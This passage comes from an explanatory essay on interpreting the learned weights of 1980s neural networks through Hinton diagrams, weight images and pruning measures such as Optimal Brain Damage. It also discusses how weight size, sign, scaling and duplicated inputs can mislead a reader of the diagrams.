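| Share of training examples | 19.8% | 29.6% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. A perfect solver would always be right except when on and off units alternate around the ring, because left and right shifts then give the same result. Only 2 of the 70 possible rows with four active units have this pattern, so almost all of the errors come from the network rather than from ambiguity in the task.

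Training frequency does not explain the pattern either, since the network did best on inputs with five active units, which made up less than 5% of its training examples, and worst on inputs with one, which made up almost 20%. An input with one active unit contains only one of the 24 possible matching pairs (8 positions × 3 shifts). Judging from the drawing, many of these pairs probably had no detector. The network had just enough hidden units for one detector per pair, but five did little, and others had the on–off–on arrangement, which needs two active neighbours and so cannot come on for such an input. This may explain the pattern, because inputs with more active units contain several pairs, so one missing detector matters less.

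The low score at seven active units has a different explanation. Only about one training example in 800 had a row like that, and with seven units on, most pairs of positions are both on regardless of the shift, so the pair detectors are nearly useless.

This explanation draws on both the picture and the accuracy figures, which support each other to some degree, but neither proves it. The accuracy shows that the network as a whole had learned something about shifts, while the role of any one hidden unit is still inferred from its weights. Because there are only 2⁸ × 3 = 768 possible inputs, a program could run a stronger test by presenting all of them and recording when each hidden unit comes on.

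### Whether the same detectors return

cybertronai's *Shifter / shift-direction inference*, an entry in the same collection, retrained the network with 24 hidden units and drew it in the 1986 layout. The training was different in several ways. The program used contrastive divergence, a shortcut that Hinton published in the 2000s. Where the original method let the free-running network settle from a random state, the shortcut starts it from a training example and stops after a single round of updates. The new version also had no connections between visible units, which according to cybertronai the original network had. It trained on all 768 cases equally often, so that on average half of the first row was on and not 30%. Training took about 7.5 seconds on a laptop.

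The pair detectors appeared again. In the clearest one, the strongest pair of weights connects to the third unit of the first row and the second unit of the second row, which matches a left shift. This detector also separates the two shifts strongly at the output, with weights of +6.09 to "shift left", +0.13 to "no shift" and −5.60 to "shift right". cybertronai sorts the hidden units into 10 for no shift, 7 for left and 7 for right.

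That count makes the network look tidier than it is, because the program classed each unit by the largest of its three output weights. Even a unit with weak, diffuse weights and no clear preference gets a class. The entry states that the network uses all 24 units productively, but elsewhere it raises the possibility that several weak units are redundant. The 1986 observation about units that do little seems to hold here too, though nobody tested it by removing any. The clearest detector was also the unit that the program picked as most interpretable in a single training run. The entry says that units favouring a left shift "reliably" have a pair at the right offset, but it gives no count.

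cybertronai doesn't mention the no-shift detector with two negative weights and positive neighbours. The change in training examples should not have discouraged it. With half the units on, on–off–on occurs at a given position in 12.5% of unshifted inputs, twice as often as in 1986, while a matching active pair gives a probability of "no shift" of only 0.5. The detector may depend on the original training method, or it may be in the new drawing without anyone having looked for it. A summary based on the strongest single pair would miss it.

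The new network was right in 92.3% of the 768 cases. The published accuracies for left, none and right are 86.7%, 94.9% and 93.8%, which average 91.8%, so they probably come from a separate evaluation with different random choices. The original network's accuracy was about 81%, if the 1986 figures are weighted so that every case counts equally and the network is assumed to guess when the row is entirely on or off. The new network's errors again fell mostly where few or nearly all units were on. An earlier version from the same project, with 80 hidden units, reached only about 87%, so the number of hidden units does not account for the improvement.

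The pair detectors reappeared under a different training method, which is good evidence that they follow from the task. Their return is not surprising, because a combination of one unit from each row is the smallest feature that carries any information about the shift. The less obvious detector would have been a harder test of how far the 1986 drawing generalises, but the reproduction leaves it unclear whether that detector also reappears.

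### The mirror-image weights

The symmetry network trained by Rumelhart and colleagues is a simpler case, because they printed every weight as a number and a reader can prove from those numbers that a symmetrical row adds up to zero. Squares for this network come from cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, which retrained it from 30 random starts. In the run it drew, weights at mirrored positions had equal magnitudes and opposite signs, in the ratio 1 : 1.99 : 3.97. Only 20 of the 30 runs solved the task, 17 of them with the 1 : 2 : 4 ratio and 3 with a different ratio that also worked. The other 10 stalled at or near 56 out of 64, the accuracy a network gets by answering "not symmetrical" every time. The largest pair can be at any of the three positions. In the 1986 network it is the outermost pair, 14.2 and −14.2, while in cybertronai's drawing it is the innermost, although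 cybertronai claims an exact match with the original figure. The two networks use the same method, but their squares would form different patterns when compared position by position. The caption also gives the area of each square as proportional to the square root of the weight. If that is accurate, magnitudes of 1 : 2 : 4 appear as areas of 1 : 1.4 : 2.

### Regularities a reader can look for

Five kinds of regularity account for most of what these drawings revealed:

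- Patterns of sign are the easiest to read and the least affected by errors in judging area. The encoder's codes and the opposite halves of the symmetry network are both visible from colour alone.
- Locality means that a unit's large weights lie close together, as in the shifter's diagonal pairs. It shows up only when the squares follow the order of the inputs.
- Repetition appears as one arrangement of squares in several blocks, moved along by some number of positions. It is stronger evidence than a single striking block, since chance is less likely to produce the same arrangement several times.
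- Unused units appear as blocks of very small squares. Small weights are a reason to try removing a unit, but the drawing does not show what the removal would cost.
- Stages of learning are visible only in a series of drawings, like the encoder's at 4, 60 and 120 cycles. The finished network keeps some traces of them, such as the strong inhibition between two units that once shared a code, but a reader without the earlier drawings would not know where it came from.

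## Input weights drawn as pictures

A row of an input weight matrix holds one weight for each pixel, with the rows of the image laid end to end. In a 15 by 15 image, two pixels that touch vertically are 15 columns apart in the matrix row, so a vertical line in the weights becomes 15 separate marks. Cutting the matrix row into 15 equal pieces and stacking them restores the line and produces a weight image, which contains the same numbers as the row.

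### The input that excites a unit most

A weight image has the same layout as the inputs, but how accurately it shows what the unit responds to depends on which inputs are possible.

A unit's activity rises with its total input, and the bias adds the same amount whatever the input is. The input that excites the unit most is therefore the one with the largest weighted sum Σ wᵢyᵢ. Without some limit there is no such input, because doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the sum. One way to set a limit is to fix the length of the input, |y| = √(Σ yᵢ²). The sum can be written as

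Σ wᵢyᵢ = |w| |y| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the list of weights and the list of inputs. With both lengths fixed, only the angle can vary, and the sum is largest when θ is zero. That happens when the input is proportional to the weights. In this case the weight image is the preferred input, up to overall brightness.

The other way is to limit each pixel separately. If pixels are only on or off, each one adds either its weight or nothing to the sum, so the best input turns on every pixel with a positive weight and leaves off every pixel with a negative one. A pixel with a weight of 0.01 is as fully on as one with a weight of 10. The best input is the same if pixels can be any shade of grey between 0 and 1, because raising a positively weighted pixel always raises the sum.

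The two cases differ even in a 3 by 3 image. The made-up weights below form a rough vertical bar, and their squares sum to 25, so |w| = 5.

| Row of pixels | Weights | Best input of length 2 | Best on/off input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2, −1 | 0.4, 0.8, −0.4 | on, on, off |
| Middle | −1, 3, 0 | −0.4, 1.2, 0 | off, on, either |
| Bottom | −1, 2, −2 | −0.4, 0.8, −0.8 | off, on, off |
| Weighted sum | | 10 | 8 |

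The best on/off input has four pixels on, so its length is also 2 and the two sums are comparable. The first sum is larger because a negative input on a negative weight adds to it. Negative inputs make sense if they measure brightness relative to an average. If the inputs are plain light intensities, they cannot be negative, and the best input of length 2 is proportional to the positive weights and zero elsewhere, with a sum of about 8.5.

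A clean vertical bar, with only the middle column on, has a weighted sum of 7. Turning on the top left pixel adds 1, although its weight is a third of the largest and looks like a blemish on the bar. The effect grows with the size of the image. If five pixels in a 256-pixel image have weights of 1 and another 125 have weights of 0.05, the five bright pixels add 5 to the sum when they are all on, and the 125 faint ones add 6.25. A reader would see a small bright patch and could easily take the rest for background.

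When inputs are either on or off, the signs of the weights matter more than their sizes. The smallest weights are the most likely to change sign with a little more training.

The argument applies only to units that receive the pixels directly. A unit's preferred input may not resemble anything in the training data. A large weight also doesn't necessarily mean that a pixel is informative, because the pixel could be on all the time.

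### Filters for rising sounds

Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, published the clearest early example with a spectrogram. The speech researcher Alex Waibel suggested the task. The input was a synthetic spectrogram with six frequency bands and nine time steps. The network had to tell whether a signal was a horizontal track or one that began by rising through two bands and then levelled off. It had 54 input units, 24 hidden units and 2 output units.

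The program gave each signal cell a value of 0.4 and each background cell 0.1, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the signal and 0.1 to the background. Non-risers had six possible frequencies and risers had four. Each of these could start at five different times, which makes 50 patterns before the noise.

A riser and a non-riser with the same onset and final frequency differ in only four cells. Two of these cells are part of the signal if the track rises, and the other two are if it does not. The natural filter for that one comparison has positive weights on the first two cells and negative weights on the other two. But there are 20 such comparisons, and the network has no advance information about which one applies.

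Plaut and Hinton printed the filters with squares for the weights, arranged as in the spectrogram. They put the units with positive weights to the "riser" output at the top. These units' weights are concentrated on the part of the spectrogram that distinguishes the two kinds of signal, and together the units cover every frequency and onset time. Each filter covers several cases and shares each one with several others. Plaut and Hinton called the set an "ecology" in which each filter fills a niche that the others leave.

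Plaut and Hinton used weight decay, which probably contributed to this clarity. A weight then stays large only if the error gradient keeps pushing it away from zero, and once training has settled, its size is proportional to how steeply the error changes with it. They wrote that weight decay made the detectors much easier to understand.

They also changed the training data. They first trained the network on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. The network has 1,344 weights, more than one for each example, and it learned to use accidental patterns in the noise to decide the difficult cases, so it did poorly on new examples. In the second attempt, they trained it on 10,000 blocks of 25 examples, all of them new, and the printed filters come from that network. Filters from the first attempt would presumably have contained weights tuned to the accidental patterns as well as useful ones, but a weight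 image doesn't show which are which.

The final network was right 97.8% of the time. Plaut and Hinton thought this was close to the best possible score, because noise sometimes makes a riser look more like a non-riser. The score is evidence that the filters work as a set, but the claim that each one has a niche is based on visual inspection, and the figure shows only some of the 24.

Plaut and Hinton used the pictures to make an argument about filter design. The best input weights for a filter depend on its output weights and on all the other filters, so they considered finding those weights by analysis intractable. They proposed using back-propagation to explore possible filters, even if the brain does not learn that way.

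### An edge task without edge detectors

The second network in the same paper produced pictures that were unexpected given its task. Each input was a 15 by 15 image containing one straight, slightly blurred edge between a darker and a lighter area. The program generated a new edge for every trial, varying its orientation, position and contrast. The 36 output units represented a 6 by 6 grid of orientations and distances from the centre of the image. The network had only 18 hidden units between its inputs and outputs, which Plaut and Hinton compared to the optic nerve.

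After long training the network was almost perfect, but the hidden units, they wrote, "do not look like edge detectors". Many of the weight images had a positive centre and a negative surround, or the reverse, much like the receptive fields of ganglion cells in the retina (the regions of the input that affect each cell). Each edge activated many hidden units, and each unit helped detect many edges.

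The preferred-input argument gives a correct but unhelpful answer for these units. A unit with a positive centre and a negative surround responds most to a bright spot on a dark ground, but the network was never given a spot as input, so what matters is how the unit responds to edges. If its weights were perfectly round, its response to an edge would depend on the edge's contrast, its distance from the centre and which side was lighter, but not on its orientation. The network could recover the orientation only by comparing several units with centres in different places. That fits Plaut and Hinton's observation that many units take part in detecting each edge, although they did not test this explanation.

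The fields also spread over the whole image. Plaut and Hinton's explanation was that each image contained only one edge, so evidence from any part of it could be useful. If each image had several edges, a wide field would mix them up. The shape of a weight image therefore depends on what the training images leave out as well as on the task.

### Compressing a photograph

In *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images*, Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987) trained a network to reproduce 8 by 8 patches of a photograph after passing them through a smaller number of hidden units. They did not specify which features the hidden units should detect. The main version had 64 inputs, 16 hidden units and 64 outputs. The training data were 150,000 patches taken at random from one digitized photograph of a research group at the University of California, San Diego.

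With the activity of each hidden unit rounded to one of 16 values, the network compressed the photograph from 8 bits per pixel to 1 (16 hidden units × 4 bits / 64 pixels). The mean squared error was 0.676% of the image's average squared intensity. Cottrell and colleagues judged this nearly as efficient as the best known compression techniques. The network also worked well on some photographs it had not seen, including one of a Cadillac.

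They drew the weights of a version with eight hidden units, one unit to a row. Each row shows the unit's input weights as seven two-tone pictures, each with a different cut-off from −0.75 to 0.75. The picture with a cut-off of 0.5, for example, separates the weights above 0.5 from the rest. A reader can estimate the size of a weight by comparing the pictures, much like reading height from contour lines on a map.

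The middle picture, with a cut-off of zero, separates positive weights from negative ones. Cottrell and colleagues called it the "canonical" feature of the unit and wrote that it gives an idea of the pattern that excites the unit most. Their inputs were grey levels scaled between 0 and 1, so by the argument above the picture is exactly that pattern. But an 8 by 8 patch of a photograph seldom has only pure black and pure white pixels, so the unit would rarely receive this input.

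A second set of pictures shows what each hidden unit contributes to the output when it is active alone. These pictures look like the input weights, so each unit adds to the reconstruction roughly the pattern it responds to in the input.

Cottrell and colleagues then asked what the weights represent, and said they had no analytic answer. They turned to the principal components transform, a standard method that describes each patch by its coordinates along a new set of directions. The first direction captures as much of the variation between patches as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. For 8 by 8 patches, each direction is itself an 8 by 8 picture. Keeping only the first few coordinates of each patch compresses the image. As Hinton noted in his 1989 survey, a network that reproduces its input through a narrow layer does something similar, although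 in principle it can also use nonlinear codes.

This network hardly used that freedom, since its hidden units mostly stayed in the nearly straight part of their squashing function. Unlike principal components, whose variance falls by orders of magnitude from the first to the last, the hidden units all had variances of about 0.1. Cottrell and colleagues conjectured that the hidden units cover the same space as the first several principal components, but with the directions rotated so that each carries about the same variance.

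If they were right, the individual pictures mean less than they seem to. For hidden units that behave linearly, the output is BAx, where x is the patch, A holds the input weights and B the output weights. Let R be any rotation of the hidden units' coordinates and Rᵀ its reverse. Then

(BRᵀ)(RA)x = BAx

because RᵀR cancels out. The rotated network has different weights, and so different pictures, but produces the same output for every patch. With two hidden units, for example, one picture could become the sum of the original two and the other their difference, after rescaling. Training from new random weights could end at any of these versions, so a reader should not look for a separate meaning in each of the eight rows. The space that the rows cover together is the stable result.

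### What the authors made of the unclear pictures

The edge network and the compressor both performed their tasks, though their weights showed no recognisable shapes. Plaut and Hinton attributed this to the data, and Cottrell and colleagues explained it by comparison with a known method. Neither group blamed bad training. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave a more general reason in Rumelhart and McClelland's collection, warning that hidden units were often "not readily interpreted", especially when a network had more of them than it needed. In such networks, they wrote, the pattern of activity over all the hidden units matters, rather than the meaning of any one.

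Hinton's 1992 article shows his digit recogniser in nine panels, one for each hidden unit. Each panel contains the unit's 256 input weights and 10 output weights, with positive weights in red and negative weights in yellow. The caption explains the colours but not what any unit detects, so readers have to interpret the panels themselves. They can check a guess against the output weights. If the red area looks like the loop of a 6, the weight to the output for 6 should be red too. The inputs record only the presence or absence of ink, so the input that most strongly activates each unit has ink at every red position, however pale. With nine hidden units for ten digits, the panels cannot be one template per digit, and units that each help with several digits are hard to name.

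### One small filter used everywhere

In the networks described so far, each hidden unit receives every input. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams tried a different arrangement for telling a T from a C in any position and any of four orientations. Each letter consists of five squares. The T has a crossbar of three and a stem of two, and the C has a spine of three with one square sticking out at each end. Both letters have the same set of distances between pairs of squares, so a network has to look at groups of at least three squares to tell them apart. Terrence Sejnowski had pointed out to the three researchers that the problem was hard for networks of this kind.

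They arranged the hidden units in a grid above the input image, and each unit received input from only a 3 by 3 region. They also forced all hidden units to have the same nine weights, by adding up the weight changes that back-propagation computed at each position and applying the total everywhere. This repeats one small filter across the image, so whatever it learns in one place applies everywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima had used a similar method in the neocognitron, his layered pattern recogniser of 1980.

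Different runs produced different filters, each after about 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams drew four of them. The effects below are calculated before adding the bias.

| Filter | Effect of a T | Effect of a C |
|---|---|---|
| Positive centre, negative surround | one hidden unit reaches +1 | no hidden unit above 0 |
| Vertical bar | one hidden unit reaches +2 | no hidden unit above +1 |
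| Diagonal bar | turns on 5 hidden units | turns on 3 |
| All nine weights negative | turns off 21 hidden units | turns off 20 |

The first filter has a weight of +2 in the centre and −1 in the eight cells around it. When the centre is over the tip of the T's stem, the only other square in the region is the next one up the stem, so the sum is 2 − 1 = 1. When the centre is over either tip of the C, the region contains two other squares, so the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. No other position gives a higher sum for either letter. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams called this filter a kind of protrusion detector.

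The vertical bar, which is close to the example worked earlier, shows how a correct preferred input can mislead. It looks like a line detector, but the network uses it to find Ts. The totals in the table follow if the middle column has weights of +1 and the two side columns −1. A bare vertical line would excite this filter most, with a sum of 3, but neither letter ever appears to it as a bare line of three squares. A T on its side puts its crossbar over the positive column and one square of its stem on the negative side, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. A C puts its spine over the positive column and its two projecting squares on the negative side, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. An upright or upside-down T reaches 2 with its stem alone.

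The last filter would appear in a Hinton diagram as nine identical black squares, which look nothing like a letter. Each hidden unit has a positive bias, so it is on unless some part of the letter falls in its region. The T's crossbar touches 15 regions, and its stem adds 6. The C's spine also touches 15, and its two projecting squares add 5. The C is more compact, so it turns off one unit fewer, and the output unit can use that difference to separate the letters. The filter alone doesn't show this, because it depends on how the output unit adds up the whole grid.

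This uniform filter was the most common result. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams attributed it to early training, when random weights push the output in the wrong direction as often as the right one. The error is then smallest if the output stays at 0.5, and the quickest way to get there is to turn off the hidden units that feed it, which makes their input weights negative. Some of these weights later become positive, but most do not. The researchers found mostly negative weights in all their simulations.

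The filters look tidy partly because the authors printed the weights as small whole numbers. A footnote says that the ratios of these numbers "are about right" but that the actual weights can be larger or smaller.

Sharing weights also makes learning easier. Hinton's 1989 survey explains that a usable spectrogram of real speech has many cells, so a hidden unit connected to all of them has many weights and needs a great many examples to set them. The network also has to learn separately that each shift in a sound's starting time leaves the sound unchanged. A time-delay network avoids both problems. Its input units hold one time slice of the spectrogram, and each hidden unit connects to each of them several times, with different delays and weights. As the spectrogram passes through, the hidden unit applies the same weights at every moment.

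In the network Hinton drew, each of the 8 hidden units receives input from 16 input units at three delays, so its input weights fit in a 16 by 3 picture. He reported that Kevin Lang had trained a time-delay network to distinguish "bee", "dee", "ee" and "vee", spoken by many men in a very noisy environment, and that the network compared favourably with the best existing method. The counts below are calculated from the layer sizes, using the eight-unit version of the compressor.

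| Network | Weights in one picture | Pictures for all input weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 9 |
| Edges | 225 | 18 |
| Photograph patches | 64 | 8 |
| Rising sounds | 54 | 24 |
| Time-delay speech | 48 | 8 |
| T and C | 9 | 1 |

A reader can take in nine weights at a glance, and one picture covers the whole grid. The shifter in the last section needed a separate block for each position, and the same arrangement appearing in several blocks was part of the evidence that it was real. Weight sharing guarantees this repetition, so it no longer counts as evidence. But each weight in the T–C filter receives corrections from every position in the image, so chance features of individual examples should affect it less than a weight tied to one pixel. Small shared filters also made the first layers of later deep networks easy to print.

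### Weights at the places they lead to

The weight images above place each weight at the position of the input it comes from. In *Separating Figure from Ground with a Boltzmann Machine*, Sejnowski and Hinton instead drew connections at the positions of the units they go to. Their network separates the parts of an image that belong to an object from the background. Each "figure" unit stands for a small region of the image and comes on when that region belongs to the object. Between neighbouring regions are pairs of "edge" units that point in opposite directions. Each unit in a pair marks a boundary with the object on the side it points to.

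The drawing marks one figure unit and one edge unit with cross-hatching and shows their neighbours in place. White neighbours have positive weights to the marked unit, and black neighbours have negative weights. The symbols do not vary in size with the weights, so the caption gives the values. A figure unit has a weight of +10 to each of its eight neighbours. An edge unit has a weight of +12 to the region it points to, −12 to the region behind it, +10 or −10 to the regions beside those, and −15 to the paired edge unit that points the opposite way. The weights are the same in both directions, as in any Boltzmann machine, so the picture shows a unit's input and output weights at once. These two units are enough to describe the whole network because every other unit has one of the same two patterns of connections at its own position, apart from orientation.

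Sejnowski and Hinton set these weights by hand, choosing the values by trial and error on a variety of outlines. They wanted the attended region to tend to be figure and the boundary of the figure to normally fall on a line in the image. The picture therefore shows how they designed the network, and its regularity is not evidence of what training produces.

The numbers can still be checked against the design. In Sejnowski and Hinton's example, a line in the image gives both edge units in a pair an input of 60, and each has a threshold of 45. If one is on, the other receives 60 − 15 = 45, exactly its threshold, and the neighbouring figure units determine whether it comes on. When its random switching decreased gradually, the network filled in a rectangle correctly in all 1,000 runs from random starting states. Spirals needed a much slower decrease. Sejnowski and Hinton wrote that an automatic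 way to set the weights would be desirable, and pointed to the Boltzmann machine learning rule, which had already worked on several small problems.

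## What the size and sign of a drawn weight do and do not mean

Sejnowski and Hinton knew what every weight in their figure–ground network was for because they had set the weights by hand. When the weights are learned, readers of a Hinton diagram tend to assume that a large square marks an important connection and that its colour shows whether the connection raises or lowers the receiving unit's activity. Each assumption holds under certain conditions, but both can fail on ordinary data.

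### Why weight decay makes size informative

Without weight decay, a weight that does not affect the error can still be large, because training leaves it at its random starting value or at whatever value it reached early on. Hinton and Sejnowski credit Barak Pearlmutter with the idea of decaying every weight, and say that a weight's magnitude then shows its importance. Hinton repeats the claim in his 1989 survey for the family-relationships network, where the pull towards zero and the error gradient balance each other.

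The balance is easy to derive. With back-propagation and weight decay, each step changes a weight by

Δw = −ε (∂E/∂w + λw)

where E is the error, ε is the step size and λ is the decay rate. The weight stops changing when the two terms in the bracket cancel:

∂E/∂w = −λw

The left-hand side is the slope of the error, or how the error would change if the weight grew slightly. Once a positive weight has settled, increasing it slightly would still reduce the error, but weight decay keeps it from growing. The slope is twice as steep for a weight that settles at 4 as for one that settles at 2. Shrinking both by the same tiny amount would therefore raise the error twice as much for the larger weight, and in this limited sense size does measure usefulness.

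The Boltzmann machine version gives numbers for the shifter. On each update, the program added to a weight 5 times the difference between how often its two units were on together with an example in place and how often they were on together in free running. It then removed 0.0005 of the weight. These cancel when

w = (5 / 0.0005) × difference = 10,000 × difference

A difference of 0.001, or one extra coincidence in a thousand, is enough to sustain a weight of 10. Without decay, training would continue until the difference disappeared, so a large square also indicates a small mismatch that remains because of decay.

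Weights take time to reach this balance. If the program applied the decay once per sweep, a weight with no other force on it would halve in about 1,400 sweeps. The shifter network trained for 9,000 sweeps, so the effects of its first sweeps would have shrunk to about 1% of their original size. But a weight that stopped being useful 1,000 sweeps before the end would still have about 60% of its earlier magnitude.

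### The cost of deleting a weight

The slope describes a tiny change, but a reader who calls a connection important usually means that the network would suffer without it. Estimating that loss requires the curvature h, the rate at which the slope itself changes as the weight moves. If the error near the trained value follows a parabola, taking the weight from w to zero raises the error by about

λw² + ½hw²

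The first term is the slope, −λw, times the change, −w. The second comes from the curvature. Two weights of equal size have the same first term, but their second terms can be very different.

In the table below, every weight would settle at 2 without decay. The decay rate λ is 0.001, and the rows differ only in curvature h. If the loss is a parabola, the weight settles at 2h / (h + λ).

| Curvature | Weight after training with decay | Cost of deleting it |
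|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.18 | 0.00003 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.0015 |
| 0.01 | 1.82 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

In a Hinton diagram, the first weight would nearly vanish and the last three would look the same, although deleting the last raises the error a hundred times as much as deleting the third. Weight decay shrinks weights nearly to zero when their curvature is well below the decay rate. Above that level, a weight's size hardly depends on its importance. The very small squares of the shifter's five idle units are therefore a more reliable guide to importance than any ranking of its large squares.

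Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, compared the size of weights with the estimated increase in error from deleting them, using a network that read handwritten and printed digits. The network had about 100,000 connections, but many shared weights, so only 2,578 weights could vary independently. The researchers wanted to delete as many of these as possible, since a network with too many weights for its training data does poorly on new examples.

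"Optimal Brain Damage" defines a weight's saliency as the increase in error caused by deleting it. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would have been too laborious, so the paper estimates saliency as ½hw², where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to the weight w. The estimate has no λw² term because the paper assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero. It also assumes that the error is quadratic and that the increases in error from separate deletions add up. This last assumption avoids computing about 6.5 million second derivatives, one for every pair of weights. Computing only one per weight took about as much computation as ordinary back-propagation.

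Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised it so much that the curve would not fit on the same graph. Size is therefore a guide to importance, but a worse one than saliency, which combines size with curvature. The predicted rise in error was accurate for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, and too low after that. When Le Cun and colleagues retrained the network after deleting, they could remove about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no loss of performance on the training or test examples.

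They also charted the saliency of every weight in an earlier digit network with 10,000 free weights, and were surprised to find that several large groups of weights were expendable. They removed a whole layer, which halved the number of weights. The squared error on the training examples rose tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

Their formula for the curvature also explains what a picture of weights leaves out. For a weight from unit j to unit i, the curvature is

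h = (curvature of the error with respect to unit i's total input) × yⱼ²

averaged over the training examples, where yⱼ is the activity of the sending unit. An input that never comes on gives its weights zero curvature, so deleting a weight of 5 from such an input costs nothing. A weight of 1 from an input that is often on may be essential. This is the reason some later displays drew contributions, which multiply each weight by the activity it carries. When several connections share a weight, as in the filter for telling a T from a C, their curvatures add up, so a shared weight tends to matter more than an unshared one with a square of the same size.

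### A change of units

Suppose a unit has two inputs. One is a temperature in degrees Celsius, with a weight of 0.5, and the other is a switch that is 0 or 1, with a weight of 3. If the temperature ranges from 0 to 20, it can change the total input by 10, while the switch can change it by only 3. The Hinton diagram nevertheless draws the switch's weight with six times the area of the temperature's.

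If the same temperatures are recorded in Fahrenheit, each Celsius degree becomes 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees, so the weight has to fall to 0.28 to keep the unit's behavior the same. The bias also has to drop by 8.9 to cancel the offset of 32 degrees. The switch's square now has nearly 11 times the area of the temperature's, although the unit responds to the weather exactly as it did. For temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 20 °C, the average square of the input rises about 20-fold while the square of the weight falls 3.24-fold. If the error is equally sensitive to the total input at every temperature, the estimated saliency is therefore about 6 times as high, because deleting the Fahrenheit weight also removes the offset that the bias had canceled. A change of scale without an offset, such as from metres to feet, would not change the saliency.

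Weight decay makes this problem worse. It penalises the Celsius weight more than the Fahrenheit one because the Celsius weight is numerically larger. Two networks trained with decay on the same data in different units will therefore learn slightly different functions, and their diagrams will differ for that reason too.

The usual fix is to normalise the inputs before training, by subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then measures how much the total input changes when its own input changes by one standard deviation. If the temperatures are spread evenly over their range and the switch is on half the time, the normalised weights are 2.9 for the temperature and 1.5 for the switch, so the temperature correctly gets the larger square.

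Early networks mostly avoided the problem at the input layer because their inputs were on–off units or grey levels on a common scale, but it can arise at the hidden layer. If a hidden unit's activity only varies between 0.45 and 0.55, an output weight of 10 can change the next unit's total input by at most 1, the same as a weight of 1 from a unit that uses the whole range from 0 to 1.

Many later networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive total input unchanged and give zero otherwise. The scale of a hidden unit in these networks is arbitrary, because multiplying its bias and input weights by 10 makes its activity 10 times larger, and dividing its output weights by 10 cancels the change. Weight decay pushes each unit towards one particular scale, because it lowers the sum of all the squared weights, which is smallest when the unit's input weights and output weights contribute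 equally to it, ignoring the bias.

### Inputs that duplicate each other

If two inputs always have the same value x, a unit can receive a total of 3x from them through weights of 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 10 and −7. The unit's output is the same in all three cases, but the diagrams look very different. In the first, only one input seems to matter. In the second, the inputs seem to contribute equally, and in the third they seem to have strong opposing effects.

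Without decay, the starting weights determine which of these pairs training reaches. Identical inputs produce identical corrections, so the difference between the two weights stays the same. For example, starting weights of 0.2 and −0.1 end at 1.65 and 1.35. Decay gradually removes this difference, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares (4.5, compared with 9 for the first pair and 149 for the third).

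A pair of weights like 10 and −7 appears when two inputs are almost the same and their small difference is useful. The weighted sum 10x₁ − 7x₂ equals 3x₁ + 7(x₁ − x₂), so the opposed weights amplify the difference. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often this similar, so the weight image of a network trained on photographs can have strong alternating stripes.

Weight decay makes the weights unique here, but it also makes duplicated inputs look weak. If ten identical inputs share the total weight of 3, each gets a weight of 0.3 and a square with a tenth of the area that a single input's square would have. A reader would probably mistake the ten squares for background.

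Le Cun and colleagues' assumption that the error increases from separate deletions add up also fails for duplicated inputs. Suppose two identical inputs have weights w₁ and w₂, and the error is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)². With weights of 10 and −7, deleting the first raises the error by 50 and deleting the second raises it by 24.5, so the estimate for deleting both is 74.5. The true increase is 4.5, because the two weights mostly cancel each other. With weights of 1.5 and 1.5, the estimate is too low. Deleting either weight raises the error by 1.125, which gives an estimate of 2.25, but deleting both raises it by 4.5.

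The missing information is in the second derivatives for pairs of weights. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all of them in a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They reported that deletion by size and Optimal Brain Damage both "often remove the wrong weights" and that their method could delete more weights for the same error. The full set of derivatives can also show how to adjust the remaining weights to compensate. In the example, deleting either weight leaves the error unchanged if the other moves to 3.

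### A large weight on an input that carries no signal

An input can get a large square in a Hinton diagram even if it contains no information about the signal the unit should respond to. Suppose one microphone in a workshop picks up a voice plus the hum of a machine, and a second, next to the machine, picks up only the hum. A unit that should respond to the voice alone does best with a weight of 1 on the first microphone and −1 on the second, because the hum then cancels. Both weights get squares of the same size, although the second microphone picks up none of the voice.

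The colour is also misleading. The hum is equally loud whether or not anyone is speaking, so sound in the second microphone is not evidence against a voice, even though its square is black. If the second microphone records the hum at a fifth of the strength, the best weight becomes −5, and the input with no voice in it has the largest square in the row. Normalising the inputs changes the relative sizes of the weights but doesn't remove the problem. With voice and hum equally strong, the normalised weights are 1.41 and −1. Weight decay shrinks both weights but keeps their signs.

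A reader with access to the data can check for this by measuring how each input covaries with the unit's total input. Here the total input is the voice alone, which covaries with the first microphone but not the second, so a picture of these covariances would be blank at the second microphone. The unit would still fail without that microphone. The covariances show which inputs go along with the unit's response, while the weights show which inputs the unit uses. Both pictures are correct, but it is a mistake to read a weight as showing what an input means. The negative weights of the shifter's detectors are a milder case, since they too exist partly to discount another explanation for the inputs that excite the unit.

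### Flipped signs and shuffled rows

The faults so far come from the inputs. Another comes from the hidden units themselves, because a logistic unit has a twin that does the same job with every sign reversed. The logistic function satisfies

σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x)

so reversing the signs of a hidden unit's bias and all its input weights turns its activity y into y′ = 1 − y. Suppose the unit has an output weight v to an output unit with bias c. Its effect there is

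c + vy = c + v(1 − y′) = (c + v) − vy′

The output unit therefore receives the same total input if v becomes −v and its bias becomes c + v. Doing this for every output unit leaves the network's behaviour unchanged on every input.

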